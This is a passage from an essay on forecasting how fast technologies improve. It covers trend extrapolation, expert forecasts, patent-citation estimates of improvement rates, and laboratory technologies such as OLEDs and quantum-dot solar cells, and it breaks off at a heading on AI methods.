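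To check this, they treated each past date as the present, fitted the trend to the five latest yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula implies. The squared errors were about twice as large as a pure random walk would give, because a good or bad year tends to carry over partly into the next. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast.

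Forecasts also improved when Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. This is the best evidence that a technology's improvement rate is fairly stable, because if rates drifted quickly, older data would make forecasts worse. Lafond and colleagues later found that using production instead of time would not have helped much, because the two kinds of forecast usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

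Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more from year to year, which makes it hard to measure the improvement rate of a young technology. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of the yearly changes was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate, so for a typical technology the yearly noise is almost as large as the yearly trend. After five years of data, the standard error of the measured rate is about 40% of the rate, and more if one year's fluctuation carries over into the next. Five years of data may therefore be too few to show that a challenger is improving twice as fast as the incumbent.

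Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how uncertain such forecasts can be. Using 33 years of price changes up to 2013, they expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, and put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Their central forecast for 2024 was about $0.27 a watt in 2013 money, with a 95% range from about $0.06 to $1.28. In 2024, panels on the world market cost roughly $0.10 a watt, or less than $0.08 in 2013 money. This was within the forecast range only because the range was so wide, with a top more than 20 times its bottom.

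They also calculated the odds that solar panels would become cheaper than a rival technology. Suppose the rival costs a third as much and does not get cheaper. If the price of solar panels falls 10% a year, the odds are even after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years. By the same formula, the odds take about 32 years to reach 90%, even if the rival's price never changes. So a faster rate of improvement can make a challenger more likely than not to win long before anyone could be confident that it will.

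### Technologies that left no long record

A technology that improved quickly for five years and was then abandoned is unlikely to appear in any of these records. Both Magee's group and Farmer and Lafond chose technologies largely because long series were available, and people seldom keep measuring a product for decades after everyone stops buying it. Bubble memory, for example, is not among the 30 domains, although the set does include some technologies that are not winners, such as flywheels, fuel cells and superconductors.

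This problem is worse in Farmer and Lafond's test. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant decline. They judged this from the whole record, which no forecaster could have done at the time. The test therefore shows how well trends continue in technologies that kept improving, but not how likely a young technology is to be one of them, which is what a funder would most like to know.

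The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies, 39 belong to the chemical industry, and many of those records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The post-war chemical industry may not be a good guide to how a new kind of computer will improve.

Even established technologies can stop improving for a long time. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 performance records with 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average and ranged from 5 to 78. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye from records they already had, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, some technologies will probably plateau within the span of a ten-year forecast.

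Trying to predict the plateau can be worse than ignoring it. Magee fitted an S-curve to the data that Gordon Moore had in 1965 and got an upper limit of fewer than 10,000 transistors per chip. By 2008 chips had about a billion. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) adds that a slowdown in sales does not signal a plateau. For the 18 products studied, including cars, refrigerators and personal computers, the underlying technologies kept improving at the same pace after adoption of the products had slowed.

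### Trend lines against experts

Given these problems, one alternative is to ask people who know the technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with model-based ones for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' earlier forecasts, made their own from data up to the same dates, using either time or cumulative production, and checked both against 2019 costs.

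The simple models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030, so they were more confident despite their worse record. Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* includes the caveat that the study covered one period and six technologies whose costs tend to move together, so they are not six independent tests.

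Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts erred in the opposite direction, with progress slightly slower than predicted. Trend forecasts thus have no constant bias to correct. Expert forecasts are not always too pessimistic either. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, and many of the people best placed to make them had an interest in building the plants. *Clean technology cost projections*, a recent collection of cost data, notes that many projections are still too pessimistic about newer technologies such as solar panels and batteries.

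A trend forecast also needs expert judgment, because someone has to choose the model. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolyzers, which split water to make hydrogen. The same learning rate gives quite different future costs depending on whether manufacturers in one region learn from those in another, and there are good arguments for several different assumptions about this.

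A newer method relies on a question experts can answer more reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that in 2024 Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project has to customize them. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. The method needs no cost history for the new technology, and it resembles Basnet and Magee's idea that interactions between parts slow a technology's improvement. When Sievert and colleagues applied it to past data for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, their cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. All three technologies had already reached the market, though, so the method has not yet been tested on one that failed.

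## Estimating a rate from patents when no performance record exists

Patents offer another way to estimate how fast a technology is improving when there is no record of its cost or performance. Such records are often missing. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in fields as large as software and clinical medicine. The domains with good records account for less than 15% of US patents. The problem is worst for young technologies, because a rate measured from only a few years of data has a large error.

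Inventors often file patents long before a product has a price history. Each patent describes an invention, has a date and cites earlier patents, and examiners sort it into technical classes. If patents for fast-improving technologies differ in these respects from patents for slow-improving ones, researchers can identify the differences in domains where they have already measured the improvement rate, then use them to estimate the rate in other domains.

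Patents leave out a good deal, because nobody can patent a law of nature and companies keep some inventions secret. Clancy's *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* describes patents as a biased sample of inventive activity that is still useful after adjusting for the biases. According to surveys it cites, companies with at least one patent perform more than 90% of American research and development, though that doesn't mean they patent 90% of what they find.

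### Finding a technology's patents

Magee's group began by reading thousands of patents to pick out the relevant ones. This took months, and two readers might choose entirely different sets for the same technology, according to MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change*. In 2012 Benson and Magee found a faster approach, the classification overlap method.

Until mid-2015, the US Patent Office classified patents under two systems at once, its own and an international one, and the method relies on having both. A single class often mixes several technologies, but patents that share a class in both systems tend to belong to one technological domain. The researchers first run a keyword search and find the class in each system that best represents the results. They then take every patent that belongs to both classes, whether or not it contains the keywords.

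For milling machines, which cut metal with a rotating tool, the two patent classes are 409 in the American system and B23C in the international one. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists 2,315 patents in this set and puts their relevance at 93%. Across the 28 original domains, relevance ranges from 67% for electrical telecommunication to 97% for fuel cells, so every set includes some patents that don't belong.

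### Ten patent measures and 28 measured rates

Benson and Magee compared ten features of these patent sets with the improvement rates of the 28 domains. Each feature stood for a possible reason why some technologies improve faster, such as more research effort or closer ties to science.

| Patent measure | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per patent in its first three years | 0.76 | 0.000003 |
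| Average date of the patents it cites | 0.72 | 0.00002 |
| Average age of the patents it cites | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Citations per patent, all years | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Share of citations that arrive within three years | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| Share of patents with more than 20 citations | 0.38 | 0.043 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of references that go to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.303 |
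| Share of citations that go to other domains | 0.11 | 0.567 |

Early citation had the strongest correlation with improvement rate. Inventors build on new patents sooner in fast-improving domains than in slow ones, where they may never do so. With ten measures and only 28 domains, one measure could correlate well by chance, but the p-value for early citation is small enough to remain significant after a tenfold correction. Benson and Magee also split the domains randomly in half ten times, and the correlation for early citation varied little across the halves, with a standard deviation of 0.073.

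The number of patents in a domain was a poor guide to how fast it was improving. 3D printing had only 300 to 500 patents and was improving about as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000. A small challenger can therefore look promising without having many patents. The weak result for science surprised the researchers, so they repeated the test with the 100 most-cited patents in each domain, and the correlation fell to about zero.

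They then combined early citation with the average publication year, which together explained 64% of the variation in k. The original paper misprinted this formula. Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, give the coefficients as

k = 0.0155·(average publication year) + 0.141·(early citations) − 31.197

For the 28 domains, the average publication year was 2000.7 and the average number of early citations was 2.96. Putting these averages into the equation gives a k of 0.23, which is also the average of the measured rates. The original table rounded the first coefficient to 0.02, and with that value the same averages give a k of about 9.3, or 930% a year.

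Even the corrected formula adds 1.55 percentage points to a domain's estimated rate for each year its patents are newer, whatever the inventors have achieved. It can also produce negative rates. Barry and Magee's group report an estimate of −10.7% a year for food engineering, one of 11 emerging fields that Benson and Magee went on to forecast, although crop yields have been rising for decades. The forecasts covered the following ten years, which have now passed, so someone could check them.

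The 2015 paper also reports that the two best measures still correlated with k when the researchers used only patents from before about 2001, and interprets this as a sign of predictive power. But many of the performance records end in the early 2000s or earlier, and the aircraft record ends in 1975, a year before the patent data begin. The result therefore shows that a domain's citation pattern is stable over time, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have used the pattern to forecast improvement rates.

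### Counting paths through the citation network

Raw citation counts also depend on a patent's age and field. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and applicants in some fields routinely cite the same few patents or their own earlier ones. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee therefore developed a measure called patent centrality, which they published in 2020.

The method treats all US patents as a network in which each citation links a newer patent to an older one. For each patent, the researchers count the paths that lead back to earlier patents and the paths that lead forward to later ones, then multiply the two numbers. A patent scores high when many lines of invention pass through it. Suppose a patent cites two others, which both cite the same older patent. Four paths lead back from it, one to each of the two it cites and two to the oldest. If three later patents cite it and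 no patent cites those, its score is 4 × 3 = 12.

The researchers then shuffle the citation network to check whether a score is higher than expected for the patent's field and age. If patent A cites B, and C cites D, they can make A cite D and C cite B instead. They make this swap only if A and C date from the same year, B and D date from the same year, and the pattern of citations within and between technical classes stays the same. After many swaps, each patent still makes and receives as many citations as before, with the same spread of ages, but the particular links are random.

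They made 1,000 of these shuffled networks and calculated every patent's score in each. If the patent in the example averages 8 across them, with a standard deviation of 2, its real score of 12 is two standard deviations above the average expected by chance. They then ranked each patent by this number of standard deviations against all others granted in the same year, from 0 to 1. A random set of patents will therefore average about 0.5.

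The domain average has two versions. One uses the domain's own patents three years after grant, when they have had time to attract citations. The other uses the older patents they cite, which requires no waiting. Triulzi and his colleagues preferred the second version because some of their domains were very recent.

Singh and colleagues offer two explanations for why centrality should be correlated with fast improvement. Inventors in a central domain may be able to borrow more advances from other fields, or other fields may be more eager to adopt a technology that is improving quickly. If the second explanation is the main one, a promising challenger that nobody has adopted yet will appear to be improving more slowly than it is.

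### How close the estimates come

To test the measure, Triulzi, Magee and their colleague picked 15 of the 30 measured domains at random, fitted a regression to them and used it to predict the rates of the other 15. They repeated this with many random splits, and with the patents available up to each year through 2015. Two versions of centrality gave the most accurate predictions and depended least on which domains or years went into the fit. This tests the regression fairly, but the choice of centrality less so, because the researchers compared many candidate measures on the same 30 domains.

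Across all 30 domains, the centrality of cited patents correlates at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate k, and a regression on the published values gives an R² of 0.63. The regression leaves roughly a third of the variation unexplained, so its estimate for a single technology can have a large error.

| Domain | Measured k | Estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 |
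| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| 3D printing | 0.376 | 0.516 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Capacitors | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| Batteries | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| Milling machines | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |

The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. That is accurate enough to tell milling machines from memory chips, but often not to compare a challenger with its incumbent. For example, capacitors improved twice as fast as batteries, but the estimates from patents were higher for batteries.

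The most worrying error in the patent-based estimates is for DNA sequencing. The estimate from patents up to 2015 was an improvement rate of 0.124, about the same as for batteries, even though the cost of sequencing had fallen at a rate of 0.84 a year from 2001 to 2013. An investor who relied on patents would have passed over the kind of technology the method is supposed to find.

### From 30 domains to 1,757

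Singh and colleagues applied the method to almost the whole US patent system. They started the overlap method from the patent classes instead of a chosen technology. Using about 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015, they counted the patents in each of the 283,824 possible pairs of one American class (out of 438) and one international class (out of 648).

Some patent classes overlap only by chance. The American class for image projectors contains 9,282 patents and the international class for electrical switchboards contains 5,147. If examiners had assigned patents to these classes independently, about 9 would be in both. Only 2 are, so Singh and colleagues discarded the pair. The two classes for combustion engines share 20,575 patents, compared with about 430 expected by chance. The researchers assigned each patent to the largest overlap it belonged to and kept the overlaps with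 at least 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains covering 97% of the patents.

To turn centrality into a rate, they used the version based on a domain's own patents three years after grant. Leaving out a correction for variance, which raises the estimates somewhat, their formula is

K = exp(6.217·X − 4.974)

where X is the domain's average centrality. For a domain at exactly 0.5, multiplying by 6.217 gives 3.109, subtracting 4.974 gives −1.866, and the exponential of that is 0.155, or about 15% a year.

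| Average centrality | Estimated rate | A measured domain nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | Milling machines (0.286), measured at 3.4% |
| 0.4 | 8% | Electric motors (0.381), measured at 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 15% | Solar photovoltaics (0.502), measured at 9.5% |
| 0.6 | 29% | Magnetic resonance imaging (0.589), measured at 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 54% | None |
| 0.8 | 100% | Electronic computation (0.763), measured at 33% |
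| 0.9 | 186% | None |

Each additional 0.1 of centrality multiplies the estimated improvement rate by 1.86. This adds a few percentage points a year at the bottom of the scale, but at the top it adds more than the entire rate of the fastest measured domain.

The preprint of April 2020 estimates improvement rates from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19%, and 82.7% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201 domains exceed 36.5%, the researchers' figure for computer chips. The 20 fastest all involve software, much of it for the internet. The slowest are mostly simple mechanical things, such as candles, handles, hammocks and trailer hitches.

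The figures changed somewhat before journal publication in 2021. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a range of 2% to 216% for the final version, with a different kind of software, used to exchange information across several channels, at the top. More than 80% of technologies are still below 25%. In the article, Magee puts the rate for chips at 42%, though the accompanying chart still shows 36.5%.

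### Software beyond the measured range

Measured rates range from 3% to 65% a year, and the top estimates are more than three times the highest of these. They are also extrapolations. Of the 30 domains used to fit the formula, only electronic computation has a centrality above 0.65, and the 20 fastest domains in the survey must all be more central than it is. The formula gives electronic computation a rate of 79% a year, but the measured rate is 33%, so the only evidence near this end of the scale suggests that the formula overestimates.

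The highest estimate, a k of 2.288, is hard to believe if taken literally, because it would mean that performance rises almost tenfold every year, or several billion times in a decade.

Still, some software does improve very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues' figures for training language models imply a k of about 0.94 from better algorithms, so an estimate near 100% is not absurd in itself. Software also fits Basnet and Magee's explanation for fast improvement, because programmers deliberately divide it into modules that interact little. It seems safe to say that software improves faster than trailer hitches, but how much faster one kind of software improves than another is much less certain. This matters for the patent-based ranking of AI methods, where every candidate is software.

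Singh and colleagues recommend that investors and governments who want productivity gains put more money into the fast domains. But they also found that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in its estimated rate, and inferred that advances from other fields matter much more than effort within the domain. If so, spending more on a fast domain would do little to speed it up. An investor might still profit from owning part of something that is improving anyway, but that is a different reason to invest from wanting productivity gains.

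The 2% figure also deserves less weight than it might seem to. It comes from comparing patent counts with estimates that are themselves based on patents, and the shuffling procedure is designed to remove most of the effect of class size. The method estimates only k, not β.

### Corn, metal printing and other checks

Barry and her colleagues tried estimating the rate for hybrid corn from patents, which was a real test because corn was not yet among the measured domains. Corn patents are unusual because each covers a single variety and often reports its yield. From these reports and from field trials in Illinois, Ohio and Kentucky, they found that yields rose 1.2% to 2.4% a year. They compared this with the estimate from an earlier version of the centrality formula, which also included growth in the number of highly cited patents.

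The formula estimated that hybrid corn improved by 1.5% a year when applied to patents filed up to 2005, which closely matched the measured rate, but it gave 2,850% a year when applied to patents filed up to 2013.

Companies had changed how they used patents, which made corn appear to be improving a thousand times faster than before. From 2008 they filed about four times as many hybrid corn patents a year as before, and the average patent cited about nine earlier ones, compared with two before 1998. Two companies, Pioneer and Monsanto, held 75% of the patents. In one sample of Pioneer's patents, 84% of the citations came from Pioneer itself. Benson and Magee's formula also gave wrong estimates, −1.5% for the earlier period and 51% for the later one.

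The good result depended on the choice of patents as well as the cutoff date. About half of the patents in the corn class cover inbred lines, the parent plants that breeders cross to make hybrids. Including them raised the pre-2005 estimate from 1.5% to 4.3%, and using them alone gave 16.6%. There are sensible reasons to prefer the hybrid patents, but the researchers knew the measured rate when they judged which estimate was valid, and no measured rate would be available for a young technology.

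They also looked at 70 individual patents and found that patents on higher-yielding varieties received more citations overall, but not more in the first three years, even though early citation was the best of Benson and Magee's ten measures.

Hybrid corn was later added to the domains used to fit the formula, so it can't serve as an outside test again. The newer version of the formula drops the growth term that caused the worst problems. Its estimate for hybrid corn, 4.8%, is still four times the measured 1.2%, the largest proportional error among the 30 domains.

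The evidence from 3D printing is more favorable. The original set includes stereolithography, which builds objects by hardening liquid resin with light. Its estimated rate of 51.6% is well above the measured 37.6%, though the measurement rests on only five data points. A better check came in 2024 from another kind of 3D printing, metal powder bed fusion, which melts layers of metal powder into solid parts. In *Empirical estimation of metal powder bed fusion technological improvement rate*, Alves de Campos, Torres Ferreira and colleagues set out to cover every such machine ever sold and found an improvement of 26.8% a year, compared with the earlier patent estimate of 33.3%.

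An error of about a quarter is small for this method, and someone relying on the patents would have correctly expected rapid progress. Over ten years, though, the error compounds to a difference of at least 60% in performance. The check is also not fully independent, since Magee is one of the authors.

### Technologies with few patents

In 2015, Benson told MIT News that the earlier method had too much nuance "to hand out to the masses". Magee's group has since put its estimates online, where a user can type in a technology and get a rate, a score for how well the search matched, and sample patents. The researchers also founded a company to develop the system and applied for a patent on it.

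Someone who looks up a very new technology may not find it. Singh and colleagues left out overlaps with fewer than 100 patents, which excluded about 11,400 small domains. These contain only 2.3% of all patents, but the researchers acknowledge that some may be important emerging technologies. The overlap method also needs patents with classes in both systems, and the US Patent Office stopped classifying patents in both in 2015. Researchers have to find the patents for later technologies in some other way.

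Another obstacle is that a domain's own centrality depends on later citations, so it is available only three years after the patents are granted. A funder may have to decide before then. The version based on cited patents avoids the delay, but it gives two challengers the same estimate if they cite the same earlier patents, even when one is improving rapidly and the other has stalled.

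## Thirteen technologies that improved in the laboratory before they were sold

Many technologies improve for years before anyone can buy them. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015), Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee looked for the causes of improvement in 13 such technologies, each of which had been improving by more than 10% a year. Their records cover 156 technology-years, where a technology-year is one technology followed for one year. In 129 of these, the technology had no commercial production.

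An investor can therefore measure a challenger's improvement rate long before it has a sales record. Solar cells are the easiest case. The *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*, kept by the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, shows record efficiencies since 1976 and requires a recognized independent test laboratory to confirm each one under standard conditions. A university group can thus compare the efficiency of a cell smaller than a fingernail with that of the best silicon cells.

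Because this rate was measured before production began, there was no experience curve, and practice in the factory cannot explain the improvement. Fast-growing output, which may have contributed to the rate for laser diodes, cannot explain it either.

Research effort can grow quickly before a technology is produced, and counting the years without production does not measure that effort. A fast improvement rate may therefore reflect many scientists entering the field at once, and these cases do not settle whether effort or time is the better way to track progress.

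Funk and Magee's cases exclude learning from a technology's own production, but the production of other technologies may still have helped. For example, a laboratory that builds experimental memory chips uses equipment that the chip industry developed while making billions of ordinary ones.

### New materials, process changes and smaller features

Funk and Magee attribute the gains to new materials, process changes and smaller features. In a later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?", Funk names eight of the thirteen technologies and credits new materials with most of the progress in six of them: organic transistors, organic solar cells, organic displays, quantum-dot solar cells, quantum-dot displays and quantum computers. "Organic" here means made of carbon-based compounds, and a quantum dot is a semiconductor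 crystal a few nanometers across.

A better material makes fuller use of the physical effect a device relies on. In an organic light-emitting diode, or OLED, a current puts molecules into an excited state, and they can then give off light. In the first OLEDs, only about a quarter of the excited states could produce light. In the late 1990s researchers introduced materials in which nearly all of them can. These materials allow up to four times as much light from the same current, a gain that more practice at building the old devices would not have produced.

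Process changes alter how researchers make a device. In a quantum-dot solar cell, for instance, charge has to pass from dot to dot, so the dots should sit close together. New Atlas reports that a team at UNIST, a Korean university, found a way to anchor them more closely. The closer spacing and a new dot material together raised the record efficiency from 16.6% to 18.1%.

Most of the progress in the other two technologies Funk names, resistive memory and superconducting Josephson junctions, came from smaller features. A resistive memory cell stores a bit as the electrical resistance of a thin layer, which a voltage pulse can raise or lower. Halving the cell's length and width fits four times as many cells in the same area. A Josephson junction has a thin barrier between two superconductors and can switch very quickly using very little energy.

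The mechanism behind an improvement gives some idea of how long its rate might last. Engineers can shrink a memory cell many times before they reach a limit. The OLED materials could provide a fourfold gain only once, so further gains had to come from other changes.

### Five laboratory rates

The technologies improved at very different speeds. The solar figures below follow from the efficiencies in the table, and the others are rounded.

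| Technology | Measure | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive memory | Storage per chip | 2006–2013 | More than 200% |
| Organic transistors | Mobility, or how easily charge moves through the material | 1984–2007 | About 100% |
| Quantum-dot solar cells | Efficiency, from 3% to 8.6% | 2010–2013 | 42% |
| OLEDs | Light per watt (green) | 1987–2005 | Nearly 30% |
| Organic solar cells | Efficiency, from 3% to 8% | 2001–2010 | 11.5% |

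The order of the rows means little because the measures are so different. Storage per chip can rise just because a laboratory builds a larger test chip. The first test chips held few cells because the researchers only wanted to show that the principle worked. Storage per unit of area or cost, the kind of measure Magee's group prefers, would be a fairer guide. Mobility is limited as a measure because it describes a material, and a company choosing a transistor also cares about its price and how long it lasts.

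### How a small starting value inflates the rate

A percentage gain depends on the starting value as much as on the progress made. One extra percentage point of efficiency is a 33% improvement for a solar cell that starts at 3%, but less than 4% for a large silicon cell at the record efficiency of 28.1%, as listed in pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026).

Quantum dots show how misleading this can be. Someone who extended their 42% rate from mid-2013 would have expected them to pass today's silicon record in late 2016 and to reach 100% efficiency, which is physically impossible, in 2020. But NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiencies* (2026) puts the quantum-dot record at 19.1% in March 2026, and the organic record at 19.4%.

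| Solar cell | Period | Proportional gain per year | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 2001–2010 | 11.5% | 0.56 |
| Organic | 2010–2026 | 5.7% | 0.71 |
| Quantum-dot | 2010–2013 | 42% | 1.9 |
| Quantum-dot | 2013–2026 | 6.5% | 0.83 |

Organic cells gained more percentage points per year after 2010 than before, even though their proportional rate of improvement halved. Quantum-dot cells slowed on both measures, so their small starting value explains only part of the fall in their proportional rate.

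Percentage points are not always the better choice. A solar panel that goes from 3% to 6% efficiency delivers twice as much electricity, but a solar farm's owner would not buy either version, so the doubling has little commercial meaning. Looking at both columns is a sensible precaution, as is being suspicious of a high rate that depends on the first one or two data points.

Slower growth in cumulative research can also lower the proportional rate of improvement. *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)*, by Almora, Alvarez and colleagues, describes the yearly number of publications on organic solar cells as relatively stable. When a field does the same amount of research every year, its cumulative effort is growing by 10% a year after ten years and by 5% a year after twenty. Under k = β·g, this would halve the improvement rate even if the returns to effort stayed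 the same.

### A metric with a ceiling

Efficiency also has an upper limit. A solar cell made from one light-absorbing material can turn at most about a third of sunlight into electricity. Light with too little energy passes through the material, and light with more energy than necessary loses the surplus as heat. Almora and colleagues compare the best cells of each material with that material's calculated limit. The best organic cells have reached 64.3% of their limit, while the best cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals whose cells have improved very quickly, have reached 87.9%.

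By these figures, organic cells can become at most 1/0.643 = 1.56 times as efficient as they are now, and perovskite cells 1.14 times. At their early rate of 11.5% a year, organic cells would reach their limit in about four years. Their percentage rate of improvement must therefore fall toward zero, however productive the research is.

One remedy is to measure the shortfall, the distance between the record and the limit. With a limit of 33%, the shortfall of organic cells went from 30 percentage points in 2001 to 25 in 2010 and 13.6 in 2026. It shrank by 2.0% a year in the first period and 3.7% a year in the second, so progress sped up on this measure too. Part of the reason may be another new material, the Y-series, a family of molecules that accept electrons from the rest of the cell. Almora and colleagues note that the field converged on a narrow set of compounds after chemists invented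 the Y-series.

Measuring improvement by the shortfall has its own bias, because it exaggerates gains in a technology that is already close to the limit. Cutting the shortfall from two percentage points to one counts as a 50% improvement, although a solar panel's owner would barely notice the extra electricity.

An efficiency ceiling also applies only to a particular design. Tandem cells stack two materials so that each absorbs the part of the spectrum it handles best, and pv magazine reports a record of 35.2% for perovskite on silicon, above the limit for any single material. An incumbent near its ceiling may therefore keep improving by combining with its challenger. Most buyers also want cheap electricity from a panel, and watts per dollar has no comparable limit. This is one reason it could rise at a fairly steady rate for decades while efficiency rose slowly.

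Laboratory records can also mislead because the cells are so small. Almora and colleagues report that most studies of new solar cells use areas between 0.01 and 0.2 square centimeters. A perovskite cell of 0.05 square centimeters has reached 28.0% efficiency, almost level with silicon, but pv magazine puts a perovskite module of 0.72 square meters at 19.3%, against 26.4% for a larger silicon module.

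### Where they stand in 2026

The eight technologies that Funk names have had very different histories since the study.

| Technology | Market | Has it displaced an incumbent? |
|---|---|---|
| OLED displays | Above $50 billion a year | Yes, in most phones, but not in larger screens |
| Quantum-dot displays | Large, mostly as a component of LCD televisions | No, it improved the incumbent |
| Organic solar cells | Small, for places unsuited to silicon; still improving | No |
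| Quantum-dot solar cells | None of any size; still improving | No |
| Resistive memory | Small, inside microcontrollers; stalled as mass storage | No |
| Organic transistors | Small and specialized; stalled as a rival to silicon | No |
| Quantum computers | Small; still improving | No |
| Josephson junctions | Instruments and quantum processors; stalled as ordinary computer logic | No |

OLEDs come closest to a complete success. The incumbent is the liquid crystal display (LCD), which needs a separate light behind the screen. In 2024 manufacturers shipped 784 million OLED panels for phones and 761 million LCD panels, according to Omdia's *OLED Display Shipments Surpass TFT LCD for the First Time*. By early 2025, 63% of new phones had OLED screens, according to Omdia's *Flexible AMOLED Displays Power 57% of Global Smartphone Shipments*. The laboratory record had begun 38 years earlier.

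No one could have predicted from light per watt when this would happen. Omdia says that Chinese manufacturers sharply cut their prices from the second half of 2022, and phone brands then moved their mid-range models to flexible OLED screens. Omdia's *AMOLED 2H25 Display Revenues to Reach $29 Billion, Falling Short of 2H24* adds that falling prices caused losses at most OLED panel makers in early 2025. AMOLED display revenue was about $54 billion in 2024 and a projected $53 billion in 2025. An investor who correctly predicted the technology's success could still have lost money on the companies making it.

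The research firm Counterpoint expects shipments of OLED phone panels to fall from 894 million in 2025 to 829 million in 2026, mainly because a shortage of memory chips has reduced phone production (황, *스마트폰 OLED 출하량 올해 7.3%↓…삼성디스플레이 1위 유지*, 2026). In screens of 10 inches and more, LCD is still far ahead. IT之家's *Omdia预测：10"及以上OLED出货量2026年有望逆势增长18.8%* (2026) gives a forecast of 38.8 million OLED panels for 2026 against 879.1 million LCD panels, or about 4% of the total. OLED shipments in these sizes are forecast to grow by 18.8% that year while LCD shipments shrink by 3%.

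Laboratories were working on screens in which quantum dots themselves glow when a current passes through them, but companies mostly sold LCD televisions with a layer of dots that improves the color of the backlight. Savastano (2016) quotes QD Vision, a supplier that worked with Sony on the first such television in 2013, as saying that almost every major manufacturer had followed within three years. QD Vision also cited a forecast that over half of televisions and monitors would use quantum dots by 2025, though it had a commercial interest in promoting that figure. The dots made LCDs harder to displace, so rapid improvement in a new material can benefit the technology it seemed to threaten.

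Neither kind of solar cell has threatened silicon, but organic cells have found buyers who need something light and flexible. Heliatek, a German manufacturer, fitted its solar film to three towers at a BMW plant in February 2026. Efficiency matters less on a façade that could not carry ordinary panels, so organic cells could sell there despite being less efficient than silicon.

The records for quantum-dot solar cells on NLR's chart may cover two technologies rather than one. The early records came from dots of lead sulfide, whereas the UNIST team used dots of perovskite, a material that other researchers had developed for ordinary cells. A lead-sulfide device reached only 13.1% in June 2026, even with two cells stacked in tandem (Nanowerk, 2026), so much of the rise to 19.1% may be due to perovskites. Someone who invested in lead sulfide in 2013 because of the 42% rate would have chosen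 the wrong material, even though the record efficiency for quantum-dot cells kept rising.

Resistive memory improved the fastest of the five but has had little commercial effect. Panasonic began selling microcontrollers that contained it in 2013, and other chip makers later adopted it for similar uses, but flash kept the market for mass storage. Also in 2013, Samsung began mass production of flash with cells stacked in layers, which allowed capacity to grow without shrinking the cells. Resistive memory's rate of improvement gave no indication of how engineers would improve flash. A new kind of memory can also fail after reaching the market. Intel launched one, Optane, in 2017 and announced five years later that it was giving it up.

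Many quantum computers use Josephson junctions in their qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Progress in one technology therefore counts toward the other, so the eight outcomes amount to fewer than eight independent tests.

### A sample without slow improvers

One technology in eight has displaced an incumbent, and only in part of its market. This is enough to reject the idea that improving by more than 10% a year in the laboratory makes success likely within a decade or so. The sample cannot show whether fast improvers do better than slow ones, because Funk and Magee selected only fast ones. The improvement rate would be a very useful signal if only one in a hundred slow improvers succeeded, but worthless if one in eight did.

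Funk and Magee's list does have one advantage over the long performance records, which tend to leave out abandoned technologies. They published it before most of the outcomes were clear, so it includes technologies that later failed. The outcome for OLEDs was already clear, since they were in millions of phones by 2015.

Funk became pessimistic about technologies that depend on new science. Among 143 start-ups valued at over a billion dollars, he found only eight whose patents cited more than ten scientific papers, and six of those worked in biotechnology or bioelectronics. None made quantum dots, superconductors, quantum computers or new kinds of display or solar cell. But looking only at start-ups misses some of these technologies, such as OLEDs, because large companies like Samsung and LG built that industry.

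Funk's other test comes closer to providing a comparison group. Between 2001 and 2005, *MIT Technology Review* named 40 technologies as coming breakthroughs, without requiring any particular rate of improvement. Funk found sales figures for 33 of them. Only four had sales above $10 billion a year, and 14 had less than $100 million. Success was therefore also rare among technologies that well-informed people had picked by judgment. The two lists are too different to show which selection method works better, and ten or fifteen years is a short time to judge them, given that OLEDs needed almost four decades.

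A proper test would start with every technology that laboratories were developing in a given year, including those that were barely improving. It would record each one's improvement rate and research spending at the time, then count the successes 20 or 30 years later.

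## A patent-based ranking of AI methods and what followed

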